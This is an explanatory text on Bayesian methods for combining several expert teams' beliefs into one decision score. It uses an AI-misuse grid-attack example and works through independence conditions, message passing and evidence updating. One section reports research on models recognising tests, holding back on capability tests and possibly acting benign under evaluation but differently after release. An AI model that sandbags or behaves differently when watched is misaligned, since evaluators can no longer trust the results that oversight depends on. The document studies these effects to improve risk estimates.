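With three teams, anyone can see from the formula which averages the coordinator needs. For larger systems, Leonelli and colleagues worked out a general rule. They start with the expected loss that the coordinator would calculate if it knew every parameter. If h₀ and h₁ stand for the threat team's two probabilities, 0.01 and 0.05, this is

$10 billion × [h₀ + (h₁ − h₀) × a × b]

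This is a sum of terms, and each team contributes at most one factor to each term. Leonelli and colleagues call an expected loss of this form *algebraic*. For option d and m teams, the general form is

L(d | θ) = Σₜ kₜ(d) × λₜ₁(θ₁, d) × … × λₜₘ(θₘ, d)

Here t numbers the terms, kₜ is the agreed weight of term t, and θᵢ is all of team i's parameters. λₜᵢ is the factor that team i contributes to term t, and it equals 1 if the team contributes nothing. A factor can be any function of the team's own parameters. The a² in the squared loss counts as a single factor because the capability team can compute its average alone.

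The coordinator then has to average this expression over everything the teams are unsure about. The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, so it can take the terms one at a time. The average of a product does not always equal the product of the averages. *Score separability* is the condition that it does, for every term whose weight is not zero:

E(λₜ₁ × … × λₜₘ) = E(λₜ₁) × … × E(λₜₘ)

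where E stands for the average. In the grid example, the average of (h₁ − h₀) × a × b has to equal 0.04 × 0.30 × 0.20. Every team must accept this equation as part of the shared structure.

Lemma 1 of the paper connects this condition to adequacy. If the expected loss is algebraic, score separability holds and each team sends the averages of its own factors, then the system is adequate. The proof is short. Write μₜᵢ for the average of λₜᵢ, and replace each average of a product with the product of the averages:

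L(d) = Σₜ kₜ(d) × μₜ₁(d) × … × μₜₘ(d)

Every term on the right-hand side is either a weight the group has agreed on or a number a team has sent, so there is only one possible answer.

*Quasi independence* is a similar condition on the whole formula. If q stands for the polynomial and λᵢ for all of team i's factors, it requires that

E[q(λ₁, …, λₘ)] = q(E(λ₁), …, E(λₘ))

Putting the averages into the formula gives the average of the formula whenever every term separates. The total could also be correct because the errors in two terms happened to cancel, but no group could plan on that.

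Most of the factors in practice are powers of parameters, or powers multiplied together. The group can then state what it needs as *moment independence*. Parameters θ₁ to θₙ have moment independence of a given order if

E(θ₁^a₁ × … × θₙ^aₙ) = E(θ₁^a₁) × … × E(θₙ^aₙ)

for all powers a₁ to aₙ up to that order. The basic grid score needs order (1, 1) for the capability and safeguards parameters, and the squared loss needs order (2, 2).

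Fully independent parameters satisfy this equation for all powers, because if a and b are independent, so are a² and b². Leonelli and colleagues mistakenly remark that ordinary independence guarantees it only for first powers, but their results don't depend on this remark. Moment independence is still the weaker condition because it covers only the powers that appear in the loss. The parameters of real AI evaluators may or may not satisfy it.

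Theorem 2 identifies the necessary products for a common type of network. Each team owns one variable, and each variable is a weighted sum of the variables that point to it, plus a random error:

Yᵢ = θ₀ᵢ + Σⱼ θⱼᵢ × Yⱼ + εᵢ

The total loss is the sum of a separate loss for each variable Yᵢ, and each of these is a polynomial of some degree nᵢ, such as 2 if it contains squares. Substituting the equations into one another turns each Yᵢ into a sum of products of parameters, with one product for each path of arrows leading to it. Raising this sum to powers up to nᵢ gives a list of longer products. The system is adequate if moment independence holds for these products.

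The grid formula has the same structure. B can't happen without A, so the model's only path is from A to B to H, and it contributes a × b × (h₁ − h₀).

### The school-meals example

Leonelli and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a decision about whether Warwickshire should raise, lower or maintain the number of pupils eligible for free school meals. The network has four variables. Doctors and public health experts are responsible for health, teachers and school representatives for educational attainment, sociologists for social cohesion, and politicians and policymakers for cost. Arrows run from health to each of the other three variables and from educational attainment to social cohesion.

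Four paths lead to social cohesion: one begins there, one comes from education, one comes directly from health, and one comes from health through education. Leaving out the random errors,

social cohesion = θ₀₃ + θ₂₃θ₀₂ + θ₁₃θ₀₁ + θ₂₃θ₁₂θ₀₁

The last product involves three teams. The doctors supply θ₀₁, the average level of health. The teachers supply θ₁₂, the effect of health on education, and the sociologists supply θ₂₃, the effect of education on social cohesion. The sociologists also supply θ₁₃, the direct effect of health on social cohesion. When θ₁₃ and θ₂₃ appear in the same term, the sociologists send the average of the product θ₁₃θ₂₃. The condition applies only between teams, so the uncertainties in θ₁₃ and θ₂₃ can be related in any way.

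The number of terms the coordinator must handle depends heavily on the measure of value. Leonelli and colleagues gave each variable a utility with a squared term and first added the four utilities. The expected utility then had 36 terms. They also tried a "multilinear" utility, which includes products of the separate utilities, so that poor health can matter more when education is also poor. This increased the number of terms to 3,869 and the highest power of the doctors' θ₀₁ from 2 to 8. Symbolic algebra software still produced the longer formula immediately.

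These are the scores, where higher is better:

| Number of eligible pupils | Utilities added | Multilinear utility |
|---|---|---|
| Increase | 1.87 | 0.97 |
| No change | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Decrease | 0.51 | 0.16 |

The table shows that teams could send summaries and get a complete ranking. Its inputs are illustrative, so it isn't evidence about school meals. The two columns use different measures of value, so they can't be compared with each other.

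The multilinear column also depends on a shortcut. Leonelli and colleagues calculated the higher moments from the means and variances, assuming that the quantities followed normal distributions (bell curves). Real teams might need to do the same, because an eighth moment depends mostly on extreme values and few experts could estimate one directly. But a team that assumes a normal distribution has specified its full distribution after all, and the score will be wrong if that assumption is wrong.

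### What sharing a partial model means

Leonelli and colleagues write that the teams stay coherent even when they share only a partial specification of their models. A team can leave most of its probability distribution unstated, but it has to disclose its variables, the arrows that affect other teams, the form of its equations and the averages on the list. In the school-meals example, everyone would know that the other three teams modelled health as affecting their variables linearly. Each team could keep its data and the exact shape of its uncertainty private.

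In the grid example, the safeguards team sends 0.20. It doesn't have to reveal that this is the average of 0.05 and 0.35, or which weakness its testers are worried about. However, it can't hide a variable that the threat team also relies on, such as the attackers' skill, and still expect the score to be right. (A summary can also give away more than its sender intends.)

### Computing the score centrally

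The simplest way to calculate the score is for each team to send its averages to the coordinator, who puts them into the formula. The teams don't see one another's averages. When one team revises its averages, the other teams don't have to do anything. For example, if the safeguards team's mean falls from 0.20 to 0.15, the coordinator changes one number and the score becomes 0.0118.

Preparing the formula is the hard part. Someone has to expand it for every measure of loss the group might use, and every team has to accept the resulting list of conditions. If a team changes the form of its equation, for example by adding a squared term, the list may change for teams elsewhere in the network.

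### Passing messages from team to team

Teams can also do the calculation in stages, with each one sending its result to the next. Leonelli and Smith (2015), in *Bayesian decision support for complex systems with many distributed experts*, developed a method in which the messages are expected utilities. Leonelli's thesis sets out the steps. The calculation starts at the end of the network and works backwards, and in the grid example it goes like this:

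1. The threat team works out the expected loss for each possible state of A and B. With a cost of $10 billion, this is $500 million if both hold and $100 million otherwise. It sends both figures to the safeguards team.
2. The safeguards team averages over B. If A holds, the expected loss is 0.20 × $500 million + 0.80 × $100 million, or $180 million. If A doesn't hold, it is still $100 million. These two figures go to the capability team.
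3. The capability team averages over A and gets 0.30 × $180 million + 0.70 × $100 million, or $124 million. It sends this to the coordinator.

The result is the same as before, but the teams learn different things. The safeguards team can recover the threat team's probabilities, because everyone knows that a blackout costs $10 billion. The capability team learns only that the expected loss is $80 million higher if A holds. On its own, this figure could come from a 20% chance of a bypass that adds $400 million to the expected loss, or a 40% chance of one that adds $200 million.

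The coordinator may learn as much as it would with a central formula. In Leonelli's version, each team also sends the coordinator a copy of the figures it is about to average. From the three sets of figures above, the coordinator could work out all four of the teams' means.

These copies are useful when there are decisions to make along the way. Suppose the developer could find out whether A holds before choosing its safeguards. As in the earlier example, the stricter safeguards cut the chance of a bypass from 0.20 to 0.05 and cost $12 million.

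| | Present safeguards | Stricter safeguards, including running cost |
|---|---|---|
| If A holds | $180 million | $132 million |
| If A does not hold | $100 million | $112 million |

The coordinator keeps the better option in each row and returns $132 million and $100 million to the capability team, which takes their weighted average and gets $109.6 million. If the developer had to choose before it knew about A, its best choice would be the stricter safeguards in every case, at $118 million. Finding out first is therefore worth $8.4 million. Leonelli alternates averaging and choosing in the same way in a larger invented case, with four teams and five decisions after a nuclear accident, from evacuation to diplomatic action.

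The main drawback is that the teams have to work in order. If the capability team changes its mind, only the last step needs repeating, but if the threat team does, everyone has to recalculate. Leonelli's method also assumes that information arrives in the order set out in the network. A late result can link parts that were previously unrelated, so the separate calculations may no longer be valid.

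### Passing moments forward

Volodina and colleagues designed a version in which the messages are moments. Requests first travel backwards. The coordinator asks the threat team for the probability of H, the threat team asks the safeguards team for the probability that A and B both hold, and the safeguards team asks the capability team for the probability of A. The answers then travel forwards. The capability team sends 0.30, the safeguards team sends 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, and the threat team sends 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.06 = 0.0124. The requests produce the list of summaries automatically, so nobody has to expand one large formula.

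The number of moments can still grow quickly. In one of the paper's examples, the loss contains the fifth power of a variable that depends on the seventh power of a second variable. The second variable depends on the square of a third, which depends on the fourth power of the first team's variable. The powers multiply, so the first team has to supply moments up to the 280th (5 × 7 × 2 × 4), which no team could estimate from evidence.

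Adding arrows also increases the work. Volodina and colleagues calculated how many moments the teams would have to send if every variable pointed to all the later ones and the equations included products of variables. Four teams would have to send 54 moments, and five would have to send 258. The same formula gives 1,646 for six teams.

Real networks can require far fewer summaries. Volodina and colleagues also describe a simplified version of a tool they developed with a UK county council to compare heating technologies. It has nine variables, including fuel prices, heating demand and carbon emissions, and the final utility is a weighted sum of three of them. According to the lists in the paper, the nine teams would send only 19 different averages. The number is this small mostly because some variables have no arrows between them and the equations are simple.

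### Sharing only the boundary

Yang Xiang and others developed multiply sectioned Bayesian networks, which divide one large network into overlapping pieces. A variable on the boundary between two pieces appears in both. *Exploring Localization in Bayesian Networks for Large Expert Systems* describes each piece as a separate object that exchanges a small amount of information with the others.

In the grid example, the capability team's piece would contain A and the variables it uses to interpret its tests. The safeguards team's piece would contain A, B and variables for the filters and account checks. The threat team's would contain A, B, H and its variables about attackers. The capability team would tell the safeguards team that A has a probability of 0.30. The safeguards team would then send the threat team a small table: 0.06 for A and B together, 0.24 for A without B, and 0.70 for neither.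 The threat team would use this table to compute the score of 0.0124.

Teams can also send messages the other way. Suppose a blackout happens and nobody knows whether the attackers used the model. The threat team's probability that A and B both held rises from 6% to 24%, and its probability of A rises from 30% to 44%. The team can pass these figures back so that the other teams can update their pieces. The central formula and the backward messages give a score for each option, but updating the probabilities after an event like this would require a further calculation.

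*An Agent-Based Intrusion Detection System for Local Area Networks* (2010) explains that the teams have one well-defined joint belief if they all cooperate, neighbours start with the same belief about the variables they share, and those variables account for every connection between neighbouring pieces of the network. The last condition would fail if the attackers' skill affected both the safeguards team's piece and the threat team's piece but was not one of their shared variables. The pieces must also form a tree, with no loops.

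Each team learns its neighbours' beliefs about the boundary variables and can see how those beliefs change as evidence comes in. The variables inside each piece stay private, and the teams don't need a coordinator. But a full table for a boundary of k yes-or-no variables needs 2^k − 1 probabilities, which is 3 for two variables and 1,023 for ten. The 0.30 in the capability team's message is also only an average, so to answer the regulator's question about rates above 0.015, the teams would have to treat the parameters as variables and share their distributions.

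Both neighbours also hold beliefs about the same variable, which conflicts with the rule that each variable has one owner. Leonelli discusses a related type of network in which the teams' parts overlap. If each team updates privately, their beliefs about the shared variables can come to differ. One remedy is to have a single team set everyone's beliefs about a shared variable, but the choice of team can seem arbitrary when the network doesn't show the direction of cause and effect. In the grid example, the arrows determine the choice, so the capability team sets the beliefs about A and the safeguards team sets those about B.

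## Checking whether the teams' uncertainties are independent

The coordinator got the score of 0.0124 by multiplying the capability team's mean for a by the safeguards team's mean for b. This product can be wrong if the two teams' uncertainties are related. The usual condition is panel independence, which Smith and colleagues define as the teams' parameters being independent under every option, given all the evidence that the agreed rules allow into the calculation. Learning the true value of a would then give the safeguards team no reason to change its beliefs about b.

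### Independent parameters and independent events

Panel independence concerns the parameters, which can be independent even when the events are not. In the grid network, B can't happen without A, so the events are dependent. The parameters a and b may still be independent, because b is the chance of a bypass given that the model is capable of the attack. Learning that the model is probably capable doesn't show how well the safeguards would hold up against it.

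In one version of their food example, Smith and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which someone who already knew the two rates would learn nothing about the quality controls from finding contamination. The events are then independent given the rates, but the rates may still be linked. For example, both panels may be unsure how many factories falsify their records. If many do, contamination and poor controls could both be more common than the panels think.

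Defining a parameter badly can also violate the condition. Smith and colleagues assume that the values of one team's parameters don't restrict the values another team's can take. If the safeguards team reported the joint probability of A and B instead of b, its figure could never be larger than a, so the team would learn something about its own parameter from a.

### What multiplying the means leaves out

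For any two parameters,

E(a × b) = E(a) × E(b) + Cov(a, b)

The last term is the covariance, which is the average product of a's and b's deviations from their means. It is positive if high values of a and b tend to occur together, and negative if high values of one tend to occur with low values of the other. A coordinator who multiplies the means assumes that the covariance is zero, which is moment independence of order (1, 1).

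Leonelli and colleagues point out that parameters can meet such a condition without being independent. Suppose a is 0.3 with probability one half, and otherwise equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, while b is 0.35 when a is 0.3 and 0.05 when it isn't. Anyone who knew a would know b exactly, but the average product is 0.06, which equals the product of the means, 0.30 and 0.20. The squared loss would be wrong, though, because the second moments multiply to 0.0069 and the true average of a² × b² is 0.0057. The basic score is correct here only because two errors cancel, and teams have no reason to expect that in practice.

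### A hidden ability that both teams missed

Suppose the model may be able to break a long attack into small steps that each look harmless, and neither team's tests would have revealed this. If the model has this ability, new tools will add a lot to what it can do, so a is 0.5, and users will be able to get past filters that check one message at a time, so b is 0.35. If it doesn't, a is 0.1 and b is 0.05. Each team still thinks its two cases are equally likely, so it sends the same mean as before.

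Only two of the earlier four combinations are now possible, each with a probability of 50%. The product of a and b is 0.005 in one and 0.175 in the other, so its average is 0.09 instead of 0.06. The score becomes 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.09 = 0.0136. This looks close to the earlier 0.0124 because most of the score is the 0.01 baseline, which is unrelated to the model. The risk above that baseline rises by half, from 0.0024 to 0.0036. The chance that the yearly rate exceeds 0.015 doubles from 25% to 50%.

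The coordinator could not detect this error from the reports, since both teams' means and variances are the same as before. Attackers' skill caused a similar error in an earlier example, but skill varied from one group to another. Here a single model either has the ability or lacks it, and nobody knows which.

The coordinator can look for such links by asking each team what it would report if it learned another team's parameter. The safeguards team would report 0.35 if it learned that a was 0.5, and 0.05 if it learned that a was 0.1. A team whose report would not change is treating the parameters as independent. It may have overlooked a common cause, so the coordinator should also ask about the likely ones. The teams need to repeat the check as they learn more, because new data can link parameters that were independent at first.

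### Causes that AI evaluators share

Tests often fail to draw out everything a model can do. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that success rates on its cyber tasks rose by about the same amount each time it doubled the number of tokens (short pieces of text) a model could use. It later tested models with large token budgets on cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic work and healthcare, and concluded in July that a fixed budget can systematically understate capability. A capability team that stops its runs too early will underestimate *a*. If the safeguards team uses AI agents with similar limits to search for ways past the filters, it will underestimate *b* for the same reason.

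*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model reached its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference to its success rate. Teams may also share limits other than token limits. *Evaluation Awareness*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that outside evaluators lack the time and model access that rigorous testing requires.

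Models can also recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 746 transcripts to 12 models, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors.

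A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model could appear benign in tests and act differently after release. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model so often said it was being tested. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which such statements had little effect on reasoning models' behaviour. There is therefore stronger evidence that models can recognise tests than that this changes the results.

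The effect could make the covariance between a and b positive or negative. A model that held back in every test would lead both teams to underestimate their parameters, as in the hidden-ability example. But Li and colleagues note that a model might behave worse in a test because it detects that nothing it does there has real consequences. If it held back in the capability tests and misbehaved in the safeguards tests, the capability team would underestimate a and the safeguards team would overestimate b. The covariance would be negative, and multiplying the means would overstate the risk.

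Shared benchmarks are another common cause. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) observe in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that safety benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate heavily, so two teams with different lists of tests may be relying on much the same evidence. Leaked test material could also link a and b. A model that had seen the solutions to the capability tests would look more able than it is. If it had also learned to refuse the safeguards team's particular prompts, it would look harder to misuse than it is. Then a would be lower than reported and b higher, so this cause would also make the covariance negative.

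Teams may also use the same language model to grade their results, or different models that make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 items, mostly by deciding whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. He compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. He put this into a standard formula for how many independent votes a panel is worth:

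effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, while Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, and independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Judging sentences is very different from grading a cyberattack, but the result shows that using graders from different companies doesn't make their errors independent.

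Using a different type of grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that both made many of the same confident errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a grader marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake, which inflates the scores of weaker models, especially those from the grader's own provider. A grader that mistook useless instructions for a working attack could inflate both a and b.

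The same problem arises when teams use a language model to turn test results into probabilities. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that using language models to play the part of human experts is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system as the one under assessment. Several developers' models may also share these causes, which matters when someone adds up their risks.

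### Making the common cause a variable

The best remedy is the same as for flood risk in the food system: make the common cause a variable with its own owner. Call the new variable U, meaning that the model can break an attack into harmless-looking steps. A group that specialises in drawing out models' abilities could own it. This group reports a probability of 0.5. The capability team reports 0.5 if U holds and 0.1 if it doesn't, and the safeguards team reports 0.35 and 0.05. The coordinator multiplies the two teams' figures within each case and then averages the cases:

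0.5 × (0.5 × 0.35) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.05) = 0.09

The product is now correct because the two parameters are independent once U is known. The teams have to agree on this weaker condition instead of full panel independence.

In practice the link will rarely be so strict. Suppose each parameter takes its high value with probability 0.8 if U holds and 0.2 if it doesn't, and the parameters are otherwise independent. The capability team would then report 0.42 if U holds and 0.18 if it doesn't, the safeguards team would report 0.29 and 0.11, and the average product would be about 0.071.

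The remedy reduces privacy because the safeguards team has to report a figure for each case, not only its average. The team must also judge how the safeguards would perform against an ability that nobody has observed.

### Limits when nobody knows the dependence

When the teams suspect that their uncertainties are linked but can't name the cause, the coordinator can still work out the largest and smallest possible values of the average product.

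The means alone set wide limits on the average of a × b. It can't be less than 0, and since a can't be more than 1, it can't be more than the average of b, which is 0.20. Both limits are possible. Suppose the capability team thought a was 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, and the safeguards team thought b was 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. The average product would be 0.20 if b was 1 only when a was, and 0 if they were never both 1. The score could therefore be anywhere from 0.010 to 0.018.

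Standard deviations narrow this considerably. A standard deviation is the square root of a variance, so it is 0.20 for the capability team and 0.15 for the safeguards team. The covariance equals the correlation times both standard deviations, which gives

E(a × b) = 0.06 + correlation × 0.20 × 0.15

A correlation is always between −1 and 1, so the average product must be between 0.03 and 0.09, and the score between 0.0112 and 0.0136, with the hidden-ability case at the high end.

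These limits are reliable only if the standard deviations are accurate. If a team never considered the hidden ability, its standard deviation will be too small, and the true score could fall outside the range. The limits also apply only to the average, not to the chance that the rate exceeds 0.015. With the two equally likely cases for each team, that chance could be anything from 0 to 50%.

If the teams can judge the strength of the link, the coordinator can use a single value instead of a range. A correlation of 0.5 would give an average product of 0.075 and a score of 0.0130. For questions that depend on the full distributions, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests copulas, which are functions that join separate distributions using a chosen pattern of dependence. But there may be little evidence for choosing a particular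 pattern. Jackson and colleagues warn that the extra parameters needed to model dependence can be so uncertain that adding them defeats the purpose.

### Reporting the score across the range

When the correlation remains unknown, the coordinator should report the whole range and check whether the best option changes within it. Suppose the safeguards team expects the stricter safeguards to cut the mean of b to 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.03. As before, the stricter safeguards cost $12 million to run and a blackout costs $10 billion.

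| Correlation between a and b | Expected loss with present safeguards | Expected loss with stricter safeguards, including running cost |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | $112 million | $115.6 million |
| 0 | $124 million | $118 million |
| 1 | $136 million | $120.4 million |

The present safeguards are the better choice only if the correlation is strongly negative. The correlation might differ between the two options, so the coordinator can also compare the present safeguards with the worst figure for the stricter ones, $120.4 million. The stricter ones are still better whenever the correlation under the present safeguards is above −0.3. The developer can therefore choose them without knowing the exact correlation if it can rule out a substantial negative one. It can't yet rule that out if leaked tests are the main worry, so it would be worth spending some of the money at stake to find out whether the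 tests have leaked.

### Whether a few added variables are enough

One objection is that AI evaluations share so many causes that nobody should ever assume independence. Jackson and colleagues come close to this view, writing that most current risk models assume independent parameters and that the assumption is "rarely justified". A model that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at evading detection. They also note that the number of pairwise correlations grows quickly, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten.

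But a few common causes may produce most of these correlations. If one yes-or-no cause accounted for all the correlations among ten parameters, the coordinator would need its probability and two conditional means for each parameter, or 21 figures. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide some support for this. They analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context.

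However, variation between models is different from uncertainty about one model, and independence depends on what the teams still don't know after testing. Stronger models may score higher on both teams' tests, but if everyone already knows how strong this model is, that pattern creates no link between a and b. Also, an ability that no benchmark measures can't show up as a factor in benchmark scores. For example, *R³-Bench* (2026) measures how well models divide a limited budget among several problems. Across ten pairs of models, an index built from more than fifty other benchmarks did not predict this ability.

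Kohli's results also suggest that adding only the most obvious cause may not be enough. His nine judges could have failed together because some items were hard, so he allowed for difficulty. Three levels of difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall in the majority's accuracy, and ten levels still left between 66% and 87% unexplained, depending on the dataset. A few variables may still be enough for AI risk, but the teams would have to show that the ones they chose remove most of the dependence.

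### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct evidence would be a record of the teams' past errors. For each earlier model, the teams could compare their estimates of a and b with the best estimates available a year after release. If both tended to be too low for the same models, the parameters were linked. If the link disappeared once the teams allowed for U, adding U was enough to account for it. The record would take a long time to build, though. With 25 models, chance alone would often produce a correlation of 0.2 in either direction. Older models might also be a poor guide to new ones.

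Experiments on a single model would be quicker. Both teams could repeat some of their tests with ten times the token budget, with a different grader or with newly written questions. If a larger budget raised both teams' figures, the budget would be a common cause, and the size of the changes would help the teams set their conditional figures. If only one team's figure changed, the budget would not link the two figures.

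Some shared grading errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts cases in which several models contradict themselves in the same way, which gives a lower bound on their shared error without assuming independence. The method can't detect shared errors that don't produce contradictions. To find those, people would have to check a sample of the graded runs, including runs on which all the graders agreed. In Kohli's study, all nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on about 9% of them.

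## Adding new evidence without breaking the combined score

Suppose the capability and safeguards teams have looked for common causes and found none. Everyone accepts that a and b are independent, and the score of 0.0124 is coherent. As the teams keep testing, each revises its own mean, and the coordinator multiplies the new means. Whether the new score is right depends on what kind of results the tests produced.

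If the capability team runs the model with its safeguards off, and the safeguards team separately counts how often testers get past the filters, each team learns only about its own parameter. The coordinator then gets the same score as someone who had seen all the results. With an end-to-end test, such as a trial of the complete safeguarded model, the two scores may differ because the result depends on several teams' parts at once.

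### Twenty trials of the complete model

Suppose an outside group runs twenty such trials, and the attack fails in every one. In each, a tester with the agreed skill, budget and time tries to get the safeguarded model to attack a replica of a grid operator's network. The replica and tools differ each time, so the model may be capable of one attack and not another. For simplicity, assume that the model is capable in each trial with probability a, that the tester then gets past the safeguards with probability b, and that the trials are otherwise unrelated. Each attack then succeeds with probability a × b.

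The likelihood of a result is its probability for given values of the parameters. For twenty failures, it is (1 − a × b)²⁰. Bayes' rule multiplies each earlier belief by this likelihood and rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

| a | b | Likelihood of twenty failures | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.905 | 25% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.490 | 25% | 24% |
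| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.603 | 25% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.021 | 25% | 1% |

The mean of a falls from 0.30 to 0.224, and the mean of b falls from 0.20 to 0.126. The coordinator would multiply these means and get about 0.028, which is 40% too high. The correct figure is the average of a × b over the four rows, about 0.020. If a blackout costs $10 billion, the model adds $8.0 million to the expected loss, but the coordinator would report $11.3 million.

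An error of this size can change a decision. Suppose the stricter safeguards, which cut the mean of b to 0.05, cost $5 million to run instead of $12 million, and the trials give no information about how well they would work. The correct expected losses are $108.0 million with the present safeguards and $109.5 million with the stricter ones. A coordinator who multiplied the means would get $111.3 million for the present safeguards and wrongly choose the stricter ones.

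The teams would also struggle to calculate their new means alone. To get 0.224, the capability team has to average over both possible values of b, so it needs the safeguards team's full distribution. If each team knew only the other's old mean and treated it as exact, they would report 0.162 and 0.088. The product, 0.014, would be too low because each team would have attributed the failures too much to its own parameter.

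### Why a failure ties the parameters together

A trial succeeds only if the model is capable and the tester gets through the safeguards. The likelihood of a success is therefore a × b, with one factor for each team. After one success and no other trials, the capability team's mean would be 0.433 and the safeguards team's would be 0.3125. Their product, 0.135, is the correct average.

The likelihood of a failure is 1 − a × b, which can't be written as a function of a times a function of b. A failure could mean that the model was not capable or that the safeguards held, so evidence against one explanation is evidence for the other. Before the twenty failures, someone who learned that a was 0.5 and someone who learned that it was 0.1 would both have given the higher value of b a 50% probability. Afterward, the first would give it 3% and the second 35%.

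This link also causes errors in later updates. Suppose the coordinator does the joint calculation correctly and gets 0.020, and the capability team later establishes that a is 0.5. If the coordinator multiplies 0.5 by the stored mean of b, the result is 0.063. The correct figure is 0.030, because a capable model that failed twenty times probably has good safeguards.

Smith and colleagues describe the same problem in their food example. Suppose the only available figure is that 5 of 100 food items poisoned someone. The coordinator can estimate the poisoning rate directly from it, at about 0.05. But doing so makes the contamination and quality-control parameters dependent, so the two panels can no longer update separately.

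### The four conditions

Smith and colleagues set out four conditions that prevent this. They concern admissible evidence, which is the evidence that the teams' agreed rules allow into the combined calculation. In a slightly simplified version of their notation:

- I₀ is the evidence that all the teams share.
- Iᵢ is the evidence that team i uses about its own parameters, θᵢ.
- I* is the collection of all the teams' Iᵢ.
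- I₊ is all the admissible evidence.
- θ₋ᵢ is the parameters of every team except team i.

The expression X ⊥ Y | Z means that someone who knows Z learns nothing more about Y from X. Each condition has to hold for every option.

A system is *delegable* if

I₊ ⊥ θ | I₀, I*

The shared evidence and each team's evidence about its own part must together contain everything admissible that bears on the parameters. This condition fails if the safeguards team notices during a filter test that the model is unusually good at network attacks and doesn't tell the capability team. Smith and colleagues suggest a rule that teams pass on such evidence immediately. Alternatively, the rules can exclude any evidence that is neither shared by everyone nor held by the responsible team.

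The teams are *separately informed* if

Iᵢ ⊥ θ₋ᵢ | I₀, θᵢ

Each team's evidence then depends only on its own parameters. The twenty trials break this condition if either team uses them, because someone who already knew *a* would still learn about *b* from the failures.

The third condition, *cutting*, is that

I* ⊥ θᵢ | I₀, Iᵢ, θ₋ᵢ

Sharing only summaries assumes that once a team has used its own evidence, nothing the other teams know would change its beliefs about its own parameters. This can fail even when the teams are separately informed. Suppose both teams use the same language model to grade their results, and nobody knows how lenient it is. The capability team's grades depend on its own parameter, a, and the grader's leniency, but not on the safeguards team's parameter, b. But if someone knew b, the safeguards team's grades could be used to work out how lenient the grader was, and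 the capability team would want to correct its own results.

Finally, the parameters θ₁, …, θₘ are *commonly separated* if they are independent given I₀. This condition applies at the start, and common causes already present then would undermine it.

### Why the conditions are enough

Theorem 3.1 applies to adequate systems, in which the teams' summaries determine a single score for every option. If the four conditions also hold and are part of the shared structure, the system is sound and distributed. "Sound" means the coordinator can also adopt every team's beliefs as its own without contradiction. "Distributed" means each team can update its own part alone and the combined score will still be correct.

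The proof brings in the evidence in stages. Given only the shared evidence, the parameters are independent. Team i's evidence depends only on θᵢ, so adding it changes beliefs about θᵢ without linking it to the other parameters. By the cutting condition, the other teams' evidence then adds nothing about θᵢ. By delegability, neither does any other admissible evidence. The result is two statements:

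θᵢ ⊥ θ₋ᵢ | I₊

θᵢ ⊥ I₊ | I₀, Iᵢ

The first means that the parameters remain independent given all the evidence. The second means that a coordinator who had seen all that evidence would hold the same beliefs about θᵢ as team i.

In their conference paper, Smith and colleagues combine the last three conditions into one slightly stronger requirement, which they also call "separately informed". Each team's parameters and evidence, taken together, must be independent of every other team's, given what they all share. They note that teams can discuss such conditions in ordinary language by asking which information is relevant to what. The proof relies only on basic rules about irrelevance, so it also covers some methods that don't use full probability distributions.

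The conditions are harder to meet in AI safety evaluation than in the example Smith and colleagues imagine, where one panel models food production and another studies how nutrition affects children's results at school. Those panels would rarely want each other's data. The capability and safeguards teams will want each other's data much more often, because they test the same AI model, sometimes in the same session.

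### Which data keep the system working

Theorem 3.2 turns the conditions into a test that the coordinator can apply to data. Smith and colleagues call a likelihood *panel separable* if it is a product with one factor for each team:

l(θ | x) = l₁(θ₁ | t₁(x)) × … × lₘ(θₘ | tₘ(x))

Here x is all the data, and tᵢ(x) is the part or summary of x that team i needs and has. If the four conditions hold at the start and all the data admitted later are separable, the system stays sound and distributed.

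Independent teams start with a joint distribution that is the product of their separate distributions. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the likelihood, which is also a product with one factor per team, so the updated distribution is still a product. Each team can therefore multiply its own distribution by its own factor without using the other teams' factors.

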